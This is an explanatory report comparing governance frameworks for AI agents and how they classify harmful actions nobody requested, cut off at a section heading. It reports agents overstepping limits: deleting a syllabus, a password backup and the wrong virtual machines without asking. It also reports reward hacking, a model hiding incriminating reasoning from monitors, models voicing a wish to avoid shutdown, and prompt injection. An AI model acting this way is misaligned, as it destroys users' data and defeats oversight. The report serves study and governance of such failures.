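# How governance frameworks for AI agents classify harmful actions that nobody requested

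## What an unrequested harmful action is, and which frameworks address it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions through tools, with limited supervision. Agents edit files, run programs, send messages and buy things, and sometimes they do damage that nobody asked for. *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) describes a small case. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, used Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to renumber pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. The loss was not permanent because Dropbox, a file-storage service, still held copies.

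The deletion was an accident that served neither an attacker nor a hidden plan, which makes it awkward to classify. Since 2023, researchers, companies and government bodies have published frameworks that sort the ways agents can cause harm, but they differ on which category such a deletion belongs to. An unrequested action is one that an agent takes without an attacker causing it, and that its user neither asked for nor would have approved.

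### How an agent acts

An agent is built around a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as the reasoning core and lists what the surrounding software adds: input handling, memory, tools, and a loop that returns the result of each action to the model. The software first sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The software runs the command and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. A user who asks for new page numbers therefore sets off a chain of commands, most of which the user neither chose nor saw.

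The loop contains two controls, permissions and human approval. Permissions fix what the software lets the agent do, such as writing to a folder or spending from an account. Human approval requires a person to authorise an action before the agent carries it out. Permissions do not establish what the user wanted, because an agent may need the power to delete files for one task but should not delete any in the next. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on this distinction, holding that an agent's ability to delete the files in a workspace does not mean the user has authorised it to do so. Conventional software sets such limits in advance, whereas the user of an agent conveys many of them in ordinary language, which is ambiguous, and leaves others unsaid.

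*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023, distinguishes three parties that control an agent: the model developer, which trains the model; the system deployer, which builds and runs the agent on it; and the user, who gives the agent a task. One company can fill more than one of these roles. The paper also introduced the term "user-alignment" for a system's tendency to follow the goals its user specifies.

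The deployer's choices greatly affect how often an agent oversteps. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents on 500 harmless requests, for about 7,500 runs, and counted the runs in which the agent overstepped. Three products that let the agent proceed freely overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. The fourth, OpenHands, asks before continuing and overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product it ran in.

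Step-by-step approval is nevertheless becoming less common. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of the company's own traffic, found that experienced users of the coding agent Claude Code let it run without manual approval in more than 40% of sessions, about twice the share among new users. Only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, meaning that nobody could undo their effects at acceptable cost, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a record. Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that on several subscription plans an automated check would replace the user's approval of each action.

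Anthropic's reason was that users approve 97% of the prompts they see, many of them probably by reflex. The company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were not protecting their own code, so the gap may be smaller in real work. Those caveats do less to explain why testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline matters for every framework that relies on human approval as a safeguard. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), immature safety practices among those who build and run agents have already contributed to incidents.

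### Errors, unrequested actions, attacks and bids for power

Accounts of AI failures often group four different events together. The most familiar is a wrong answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, lists invented legal precedents and misleading medical advice as reliability failures. A person usually reads such output before acting on it and may catch the mistake. According to the report's section on reliability, people have less chance to catch an agent's failures because those failures can affect other systems directly.

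An agent can take a harmful action that nobody requested without making a false statement or lacking skill. In one scenario that Qu and colleagues built, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two project files, two junk files, and an old backup with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Three of the four agents deleted the backup too. Because they had also removed the junk, a test that scores only task completion would record a success.

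Qu and colleagues turn this into a formal definition. Let *A* be the set of actions that the user's prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly. An operation *op* is overeager, in their term, when

*op* ∉ *A*, and *op* either changes the state of the system or reads from a list of sensitive places fixed in advance.

The second condition excludes harmless reading and anything the agent considered but did not do. The word "implicitly" causes most of the difficulty. People who ask an agent to tidy a folder don't list every permitted step, so someone has to decide afterwards what the request covered.

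An action can also be unrequested without causing a loss. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a woman who asks an agent which emails she could delete or archive. The agent recommends some but also deletes a few promotions and archives several threads without being asked. She loses nothing of value, but the agent has made a decision she had kept for herself. In their matched test scenarios, agents overstepped in 17.9% of cases where doing so caused direct harm and 20.8% of cases where it did not, so the prospect of harm made them at most slightly more careful. Harmless oversteps are therefore worth recording even for someone who cares only about damage.

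An attacker can cause the same deletion through prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them against the user's wishes. The damage may look identical, but the remedy differs, because detecting hostile text does not help when the user has simply asked for a tidy folder. In another matched comparison, Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures than under malicious injections (23.5% against 17.6%), so blocking every attacker would not lower the rate under ordinary pressures.

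The agents overstepped in 19.2% of all 6,864 runs, some of which involved an attack. *SNARE* (2026), a benchmark of 10,000 runs on benign coding tasks, reported a similar rate of 19.51%. Neither figure estimates how often this happens in everyday use, because both teams designed their tasks to bring the behaviour out.

The remaining event is a deliberate bid for power, in which an AI system evades oversight, gathers resources or resists shutdown to pursue a goal of its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies this as loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The report treats the unintended behaviour of present systems separately, as a matter of reliability.

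The border between the two is less firm in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the Google DeepMind paper that sorts risks partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, the user is the adversary. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and in a mistake, it causes harm without knowing. The deleted backup could be either misalignment or a mistake. Shah and colleagues use "knowing" very broadly, to include learned biases and harm that the system makes no attempt to hide, and a log of the agent's commands would not show what the model knew about the file. They accept that their areas overlap and do not present them as a strict classification. The distinction still has a considerable practical effect, because they leave mistakes out of the paper's scope on the ground that ordinary safety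 engineering should make severe harm from them unlikely.

### The frameworks and what each one sorts

The oldest framework, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), treats agency as a property that systems have in varying degrees. OpenAI's white paper followed the same year. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, ranks the main vulnerabilities of applications built on language models in its Top 10 for LLM Applications. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published a taxonomy of failure modes in April 2025. It lists the distinct ways a system can go wrong so that designers can test for them. The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, starts from agents' capabilities. The Google DeepMind paper and the *International AI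 Safety Report 2026* cover AI risk in general, including agents.

| Author | Date | Purpose | What it sorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | June 2023 | Anticipate harms before more agentic systems spread | Properties of systems |
| Shavit and colleagues (OpenAI) | 2023 | Propose baseline practices on which the parties could agree | Duties of the parties |
| OWASP | 2025 edition | Warn developers about the main security weaknesses of language-model applications | Vulnerabilities |
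| Shah and colleagues (Google DeepMind) | April 2025 | Prevent harm severe enough to affect humanity as a whole | Routes to harm, grouped by the kind of remedy they need |
| Microsoft AI Red Team | April 2025 | Help engineers and security staff find failures before launch | Failure modes, by safety or security and by whether they are new to agents |
| GovTech Singapore | 2025 | Help organisations identify and control the risks of their agents | Capabilities |
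| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | February 2026 | Inform policymakers about the evidence on emerging risks | Risks, as malicious use, malfunctions or systemic risks |

What a framework classifies affects what people count. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of security research on coding agents, has a separate category for scope creep, which is the widening of what an agent does or may do beyond the task it was given, at once or by small steps. The category contains one paper, the benchmark by Qu and colleagues. Older tests of coding skill checked whether the agent finished the job, and most older safety tests looked for harmful consequences or resistance to attack. A deletion that nobody requested could go unrecorded in all of them, and a reader of the results would have concluded that such deletions were rare.

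A dedicated category for unrequested harm makes it possible to count such cases. In its study of auto mode, Anthropic took coding sessions from May and June 2026 that a safety system had already flagged, and graded each on two separate scales: how severe the harm was, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. A severity scale alone could not have produced these figures. They cover only flagged sessions, so they are not rates for ordinary use.

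The categories also affect what gets tested and who responds to a failure. Microsoft recommends its taxonomy as a guide for probing systems before launch, and a team that works through such a list is likely to miss failures it omits. An organisation that classifies the loss of a database as a security vulnerability will probably hand it to security staff, who cut back the agent's permissions. If it classifies the loss as a model defect, the developer has to retrain the model. Under a framework built on duties, someone asks which party departed from accepted practice.

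Four views of the unrequested action run through the frameworks:

- It is a product of agency itself, and becomes more likely as systems choose their own means and act without a person in between.
- It is a failure of delegation, which the model developer, the system deployer or the user could have prevented.
- It results from excess access, which security specialists call excessive agency: the agent had more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needed.
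- It is a risk that follows from a capability, and belongs on a risk register next to whatever the agent is able to do.

The views can be combined, and a single deletion may fit all of them. The frameworks part on four points:

- what counts as going beyond the task;
- whether irreversibility is a kind of harm or a measure of how severe a harm is;
- who answers for the damage under diffuse responsibility, where several parties could have prevented it and each can point to another;
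- whether the same event receives the same label from one framework to the next.

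## The view that agency itself is the source of harm

Chan and colleagues urged researchers who study fairness and accountability in algorithms to anticipate harms as well as document them. They chose the word "agency" to counter the assumption that developers fully control how their systems behave. That assumption suits machine learning less well than it suits programs that follow written instructions, because training can produce behaviour that no developer intended. Chan and colleagues make no claim about consciousness, and they hold that a system's agency does not reduce people's responsibility.

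### Four characteristics that increase agency

Chan and colleagues draw no line between agents and other software. They name four characteristics and regard a system as more agentic the more of them it has, particularly in combination:

- **Underspecification** is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do so.
- **Directness of impact** is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a person mediating or intervening.
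- **Goal-directedness** is the degree to which it acts as if its makers had built or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- **Long-term planning** is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time in order to reach a goal, or makes predictions far ahead.

One example is a literature review. A user with a search engine has to find papers, read them, look through their bibliographies and write up the findings. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the searching itself. The user no longer has to specify which papers are relevant and may lose the ability to do so. This resembles what economists call a principal-agent relationship, in which one party delegates a task to another that has different information and incentives.

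Autonomy on this account is a narrower idea than agency. It means operating for a long time without a human operator, and corresponds most closely to directness of impact. Many factory robots are highly autonomous, but they work within the factory and affect only the product they are making, so Chan and colleagues conclude that they have no agency. If agency comes in degrees, it would be more natural to say that such a robot has a little. Still, engineers have usually set the robot's movements in advance, whereas an agent that tidies a folder chooses its own commands.

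### The harms that follow from more agency

Systemic harms are embedded throughout a society, and delayed harms appear some time after their cause. Chan and colleagues discuss the two together because both can build up from decisions that look unimportant individually. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States. They also point to recommendation systems that use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. Such a system is rewarded for changing what its users want if doing so raises the measure it is optimising.

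The next class is collective disempowerment, in which a community loses some of its capacity to govern itself. People as a whole may gradually lose power as separate groups hand more functions to AI systems, each considering its own contribution too small to worry about. Power may also concentrate in a "coding elite" of developers, executives, investors and professors who control the algorithms.

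The last class, harms yet to be identified, contains two behaviours that could cause damage nobody has foreseen. One is reward hacking, in which a system exploits its reward signal to achieve a goal in an unforeseen and perhaps undesirable way. In the standard example, a system trained to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, left the course and circled indefinitely, scoring highly without finishing the race. The programmers had rewarded points, but they wanted the system to complete the race. A more capable model can be better at finding such loopholes.

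The other behaviour is the pursuit of instrumental goals, which are useful steps towards some further goal. Money and power over other people, for example, help with almost any objective. Chan and colleagues cite experiments in which more reinforcement learning made a language model more likely to express a wish to gain wealth or avoid being shut off. They caution that expressing a goal differs from pursuing it. Later work has tended to separate the two behaviours. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), for example, puts gaming a specification in one class and resisting correction or acquiring resources in another.

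### Where a single deletion fits

None of these classes was designed to cover a single destructive act. When an agent deletes the only backup of a user's passwords, the loss is immediate and falls on one person. The deletion counts as reward hacking only if it increased something that training had rewarded, as when an agent deletes failing tests so that it can report a clean result. When Qu and colleagues asked agents to tidy a folder, removing the backup brought the agents no such obvious gain.

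The deletion also cannot be classified simply as a software fault. Chan and colleagues accept that people can lose control of a system through bugs and poor performance, but they treat agency as "distinct from mistakes or bugs". In the folder case, the software ran exactly the command the model issued, so an engineer could call the model's choice a mistake but would find no broken component to repair.

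Underspecification and directness of impact together explain the harm better. The user asks for a tidy folder without saying which files matter, so the agent decides for itself, and its decision takes effect before anyone sees it. The agent would not have to make that decision if the user listed the files to delete, and the user could remove the backup from the agent's list if the agent submitted it for approval. Long-term planning can then spread the damage, because later steps build on the first wrong assumption.

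Underspecification, as Chan and colleagues define it, measures how well a system accomplishes a goal without detailed instructions, so an agent that tidies well may rate higher on it than one that deletes too much while tidying. It can be used to identify where unrequested actions become possible, but not to estimate how likely they are.

Harmless oversteps fit the original classes better. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent archived email without being asked and did its user no real harm. If agents do the same in millions of mailboxes, many small decisions pass from people to software, and Chan and colleagues were concerned about this kind of accumulation.

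### How well the argument holds

The main reason to accept this view is that the freedom that makes an agent useful also allows it to take actions nobody requested. An agent that needed every command spelled out would save its user little work. Chan and colleagues observe that a system that chooses its own means can search a wider range of solutions, and they cite an apparently confusing move that helped the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. That wider range also includes solutions the user would have forbidden if asked. Correcting one bad choice does not remove the freedom that made it possible, and that freedom helps to explain why damage occurs without an attacker or a malfunction.

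The comparison by Qu and colleagues gives this view some support, since the product that asks before continuing overstepped least. Directness of impact probably explains part of the difference, but the products also differ in other ways.

The view is much less useful for telling a bad action from a good one. The agent had the same degree of agency when it deleted the junk, which the user wanted gone, as when it deleted the backup. Agency is therefore reasonable to consider when deciding what to build, but it is little help to someone who has a log of commands and must decide which of them were wrong.

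Chan and colleagues respond to the objection that frequent failures of deployed AI systems should discourage companies from releasing more agentic ones. They agree that failure is a barrier but think it is weak compared with hype and heavy investment, since companies have repeatedly deployed systems that failed. Later evidence largely supports them. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), which adopted the four characteristics as its working definition, found that only 19.4% of the systems it covered disclosed a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations. Some developers may have had unpublished policies, but companies clearly did not wait for public evidence of safety before deploying agents. A year later, Anthropic reported that Claude Code was working autonomously for longer periods. The objection is also weaker now because agents often complete their task but cause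 harm in the process.

Chan and colleagues give a less complete answer to the charge of technological determinism, the worry that talk of inevitable progress excuses developers and makes regulation look pointless. They reply that a person can campaign to ban particular uses while also working to reduce harm in case the campaign fails. The two efforts are consistent, but most of the paper's discussion of the future concerns the pressures towards more agency, including profit, military rivalry and scientific prestige.

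Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) reply more directly in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treating autonomy as a decision that developers make, separate from what the agent is capable of. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, so developers don't have to remove the user from decisions as models improve. Agents can also stop on their own. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification on complex tasks more often than people interrupted it.

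### A threshold for deployment

Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that society could agree to bar systems above a certain threshold of agency from certain consequential sectors, such as energy, the military, finance, health care and criminal justice.

The proposal depends on measuring agency, but it calls for metrics without explaining how to combine four degrees into one score. For example, it is unclear whether a system that plans far ahead but seeks approval at every step should rank above a simple one that nobody watches. A score could also go out of date. AutoGPT, an early agent program, chained calls to the language model GPT-4 to pursue a goal on a user's computer, so a regulator who had assessed only the model would have missed most of the agency. A threshold limited to consequential sectors would also not protect a professor's lecture notes.

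*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues for a limit on development itself. The researchers, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, doubt that AI systems have agency in the philosophical sense, so they frame their argument around autonomy. They divide autonomy into five levels, based on how much of the program's operation the model controls.

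| Level | What the model does | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Has no effect on the program's flow | Everything |
| Router | Chooses between basic paths | How each function works |
| Tool call | Determines how functions run | Which functions run |
| Multi-step agent | Decides which step comes next and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Creates and runs new code | Nothing |

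Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, and that systems which keep some human control offer a better balance of benefit and risk. They drew on research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports to judge how increasing autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Their finding that risk increases with autonomy is a reasoned judgement, because they did not measure how often agents cause harm at each level.

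They come closer to addressing unrequested actions than Chan and colleagues did. Under safety, they warn that an agent with access to a graphical interface can delete files or spend money on a stored credit card with the user's level of control, and without setting off any warning. Under flexibility, they note that an agent connected to a bank account for shopping could drain it. Yet they also illustrate proactivity with an agent that monitors a refrigerator and buys food without the owner's knowledge. That agent has the same level of autonomy whether the owner welcomes the purchase or resents it.

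A ban on full autonomy would leave most harmful actions that nobody requested untouched. A multi-step agent with a delete function can delete a backup, and it sits one level below the ban, where Mitchell and colleagues already describe the risks from complex interactions as impossible to predict or prevent. It is also unclear which systems the ban would cover. They define full autonomy as writing and running code beyond predefined constraints, but the sample program in their scale merely creates code from a user's request and executes it, as ordinary coding agents do. The forbidden systems are already in wide use if the sample program sets the standard, but there may be none if a system must exceed predefined constraints, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) holds that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation.

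*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar position but defines a fully autonomous system as one that can develop its own objectives and lacks responsible human oversight. An agent that deletes a backup while tidying is still pursuing the objective it was given, so it too falls outside the definition.

Other critics object to the scale itself. Feng and colleagues say that earlier work, including that of Mitchell and colleagues, uses agency and autonomy interchangeably. They point out that an agent with only a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while one with many tools may keep stopping to ask. The first has more autonomy, and the second has more agency, meaning the capacity to act on an intention. A deletion requires enough of both, since the agent must be able to delete the file and nobody must stop it first. Zheng, Dong and colleagues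 at ExxonMobil (2026) make a related complaint in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They rate what an agent can do and what the company allows it to do on separate scales, so a capable agent can have a low permission rating.

Human control also depends on the person noticing the error. Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and people found the error by checking one warning system against another. Someone approving an agent's commands often has no second system to check. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that prolonged supervision also wears down the attention and skill it requires. They add that if developers count a tired user's quick approval as success, training may favour plans that are easy to skim. This would be reward hacking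 with human approval in place of the game score, though they present the loop only as a possibility. They want to keep human oversight and support it with measures such as enforced breaks and planted errors that test whether the reviewer is still paying attention.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sets no fixed limit on agents' autonomy. It assumes that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, so it recommends human decisions at defined points, with looser requirements for agents that have proved reliable. A good record at finishing tasks would not be enough to justify more autonomy, because an agent can finish a task and still overstep its authority.

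## The view that it is a preventable failure of delegation

Shavit and colleagues agree that agency comes in degrees, but their main concern is who could have prevented a harmful action and what each party ought to have done. They use the word "agenticness" for a system's ability to pursue complex goals in complex surroundings, adapting as it goes, with little supervision. It has four components:

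- Goal complexity is how hard the goal would be for a person, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve.
- Environmental complexity is how varied and complicated the settings are in which it can succeed. A program that plays every board game expertly rates higher than one that plays only chess.
- Adaptability is how well it copes with circumstances that are new or unexpected.
- Independent execution is how reliably it reaches its goals with limited human help.

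These components largely describe what a system can achieve. An agent that makes an unwanted purchase has fallen short on independent execution, so the purchase looks more like a preventable defect than an unavoidable result of agency.

Shavit and colleagues distinguish failures, vulnerabilities and abuses. In a failure, the agent does not achieve an objective, or achieves it in an unsatisfactory or harmful way. A vulnerability lets an attacker take over or undermine the agent, and an abuse is the use of an agent for harmful purposes. Unrequested actions are failures, since they involve neither an attacker nor a harmful purpose. The definition covers even the agent that successfully tidied a folder but deleted the only copy of the passwords. But it also covers an agent that crashes or gives a poor answer, so classifying an incident as a failure does not by itself show that the agent overstepped.

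### The plane ticket to Japan

In the paper's main hypothetical example, a user who does not live in Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead of shopping locally, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

Four parties could have prevented the unrequested airline purchase, so each can blame the others. The model developer could have made the system more reliable and better aligned with the user. The system deployer could have stopped the agent from acting without explicit approval. The user could have refused to let a system known to be unreliable make purchases, and the airline could have required a person to confirm the sale.

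In a talk about *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, Shavit (2024) told a version of the paper's example in which a request for a California roll ends with an AI agent buying a non-refundable $2,000 ticket. He argued that if everyone could have acted differently, nobody in particular may feel obliged to fix the problem.

This analysis does not require knowing why the agent bought the ticket. The agent may have misread the request or decided that authentic ingredients justified the trip. In either case, a confirmation step before payment gives the user a chance to stop the purchase. By contrast, Google DeepMind's distinction between misalignment and mistakes depends on what the model knew.

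### The seven practices

Shavit said the paper's seven practices came from imagining that an agent had gone wrong and asking what anyone could reasonably have done about it.

Deployers or users should first test whether the agent suits the task. Testing would expose unrequested actions that recur under ordinary conditions, such as ordering the wrong item. Rare errors are harder to find because they accumulate over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 50 steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Testers can examine subtasks separately, but an agent that handles each one well may still combine them badly. Shavit and colleagues see few better options than testing the whole agent in conditions close to real use, and they accept that some events are hard to anticipate.

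Deployers can also forbid certain actions, require approval for others, and make the agent stop periodically until a person renews its authority. Approval suits a single costly act such as buying the ticket, while periodic stops suit an agent that keeps running unnoticed. Approval works poorly when users lack context or have to decide too quickly. Prohibitions can also fail, because an agent that is allowed to send email could persuade a person to take the forbidden action for it.

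A third practice is to set sensible defaults for the agent's behaviour, which is mainly the developer's responsibility. Requests rarely contain everything a user cares about, since nobody wants to give that much background for a simple task. The developer should therefore give the agent common-sense assumptions to fill the gaps, such as that users would rather it did not spend their money. When it knows nothing more about the user, the agent should lean towards the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal. For example, it might move a backup it is unsure about to another folder instead of deleting it. Users should usually be able to override a default by asking.

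Such defaults still require judgement. The user who wanted a cheesecake expected the agent to spend money on ingredients, so a ban on all spending would make the agent useless for the task. It has to estimate how much the user would accept spending, and on what. Shavit and colleagues suggest building agents that recognise when they are unsure of the user's goal and ask for clarification, especially when the answer may change what they do. This doesn't help when an agent is confident but wrong, for example when it is sure that a backup is junk.

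Frequent questions make an agent tiresome to use and may require the user to reveal private information. Knowing more about the user does not guarantee better behaviour, because some systems use that knowledge to tell people what they want to hear. Shavit and colleagues leave open how an agent should balance conflicting defaults, and whether the developer or the deployer should build in the defaults when the developer did not intend its model for that particular agent.

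Deployers can show users an agent's reasoning and a ledger of its actions. A user who asks for help making a cheesecake and sees that the agent plans to book a flight can intervene. The ledger lets users find and reverse small unrequested changes later, such as archived emails. But a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its decision, and it can run to thousands of words per action. Asking the agent afterwards why it acted does not solve this, because its explanation is likely to be fabricated.

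Since users may not have time to read these records, a second AI system can check the agent's reasoning and actions against the user's goals. This is useful for unrequested actions that are too fast or numerous for a person to follow. Monitoring may double the running cost if the monitor uses the same model as the agent, while a smaller model may miss problems. An input that makes the agent malfunction can also affect the monitor, and keeping records of sessions creates privacy risks.

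Attributability means that others can trace an agent to an accountable person, such as through a unique identifier. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an agent to run a scam, but an identifier would also help a shop that receives an order the agent's user never wanted. Attributability prevents harm only by deterrence, and does little for someone whose own agent has deleted their files. Bad actors would also have strong reasons to forge identifiers, and some victims never deal with the agent directly.

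The last practice is to ensure that the user can always turn the agent off. This limits an unrequested action that is still under way, such as deleting several folders, but it comes too late for a non-refundable purchase. Stopping can also leave a task half finished. For example, if an agent halts after inviting two of the five people to a meeting, someone has to warn those two. Shavit and colleagues therefore suggest that agents prepare a fallback in advance, which they expect to become harder as tasks grow more complex.

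*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* does not present its seven practices as sufficient, even for the systems of 2023. It leaves out protection against attackers who hijack agents. It also gives no advice on training a model to be user-aligned, because methods were changing quickly and developers could not guarantee how a model would behave.

### Duties instead of harms

Shavit and colleagues organise the paper around duties because they see accountability mainly as a way to create incentives. They argue that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, so that someone has a reason to prevent it. Once society agrees on what a prudent developer, deployer or user does, an investigator can ask whose failure to meet that standard allowed the harm. Insurers, regulators and courts could use the same standard.

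A duty can also help prevent harms that nobody has listed. If a deployer requires confirmation before every payment, that step can stop an agent asked to buy cake ingredients from buying a plane ticket, even if the deployer never foresaw that mistake.

However, the paper provides no way to rank or count what goes wrong. Without a severity scale, a misspelt email and an emptied bank account are both just failures. Without incident categories, an organisation that kept its records in the paper's terms could not separate unwanted purchases from deletions, or either from crashes. This also makes the duties harder to carry out, since a deployer who requires approval only for high-stakes actions has to decide which actions those are. Shavit and colleagues recognise part of the problem, and describe working out how much harm an agent could cause by accident as a challenge for developers and deployers.

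The baseline is also unfinished, because every practice leaves questions open, such as how much testing is sufficient. Until people agree on the answers, a deployer who ran a few tests and a user who trusted the result can both plausibly say they did their part.

### When many agents fail together

Some harms arise from the combined use of many agents, and duties attached to a single task do less to prevent them. Shavit and colleagues discuss several of these indirect impacts. Companies may rush to adopt unreliable agents because their competitors have, which can discourage them from following the practices Shavit and colleagues recommend. Agents may displace workers and spread their benefits unevenly. They may also automate attacks faster than defences, or the reverse.

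Correlated failures, in which many systems go wrong at the same time or in the same way, are the most closely connected to unrequested actions. They can occur because developers train different systems with similar methods and data, or because agents pass errors to one another.

The paper gives the example of a company whose loan-approval chatbots normally fail 1% of the time, and a few employees handle those cases. If a rare fault disables every chatbot at once, loan approvals stop. At 1,000 applications a day, staff who usually handle ten would face all 1,000. Employees who foresee the danger may struggle to justify the cost of extra staff for something that has never happened. In the longer term, people may lose the expertise to take over.

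Correlated unrequested actions could go unnoticed, unlike a loan system that has stopped. For instance, an update might make thousands of agents slightly more likely to treat old backups as junk. Each user would see only one unexplained loss, and might have followed every recommended practice. Shavit and colleagues propose monitoring the whole population of agents as a first step, and expect society to need measures beyond those in their paper.

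### What OpenAI later kept and changed

OpenAI applied several of the practices in Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. The *Operator System Card* (2025) groups risks by whether the user, the model or the website is misaligned, which closely matches abuse, failure and vulnerability. It classifies unrequested actions as "model mistakes".

Before adding safeguards, OpenAI gave the model 100 typical tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI reports that asking users for confirmation reduced the risk by about 90%. In a separate test, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have, so the 90% estimate may assume that users catch nearly every error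 they are shown. In a later Anthropic experiment, testers let most of the dangerous commands through, which suggests that the real benefit could be much smaller.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behavior, made the loose defaults of 2023 firmer. The October 2025 version requires a "scope of autonomy" that user and agent both understand. The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the agent must pause. The agent must stay within the scope even if exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest. The scope also includes a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. Any sub-agents must work under the same terms.

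A scope can include a maximum cost. In OpenAI's example of a business trip to London, the agent proposes a total of $4,000 before booking anything. A $50 limit on baking supplies would have blocked the ticket to Japan, whatever the agent believed the user wanted. A cost limit does not prevent unwanted deletions.

OpenAI also changed the categories. The *Model Spec* uses "misaligned goals" to cover both an agent that deletes all the files when a user asks it to clean up a desktop and an agent misled by hidden instructions on a website. Under the 2023 definitions, the deletion is a failure, while the hidden instructions exploit a vulnerability.

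Written rules are weak evidence of how models behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the rules as partly a target, usually set up to three months ahead of current behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor in coding work, though the rate remained low. In one case, a user authorised it to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The model could not find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to the model's assumption that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed, which is nearly the opposite of the cautious default proposed in 2023.

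The system card also has a severity scale from 0 to 4, which the 2023 paper lacked. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Level 4 applies only when the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan, so an accidental deletion cannot be rated above level 3, however much data is lost.

OpenAI has also changed how it treats clarification. One of its 2026 tests counts needless requests for confirmation as avoiding the task. Instead of continuing to rely on extra cautionary prompts, the company trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting users' data. That moves part of the work from the deployer's role to the developer's. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. Both scored 0.44 when the test also required a correct result.

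OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, announced automatic monitoring of all the model's tool use in external deployment. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, so some of the drop may reflect behaviour that the monitors missed. Other tests in browsing and workplace settings found fewer unauthorised transactions and data losses, which makes a real improvement more likely.

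OpenAI's own rules have done less to establish the baseline that Shavit and colleagues wanted for every party. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers severe harm, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It assigns responsibility for compliance among OpenAI's own companies and gives no duties to the deployer, user or airline in a case like the plane ticket.

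## The view that it results from excess access

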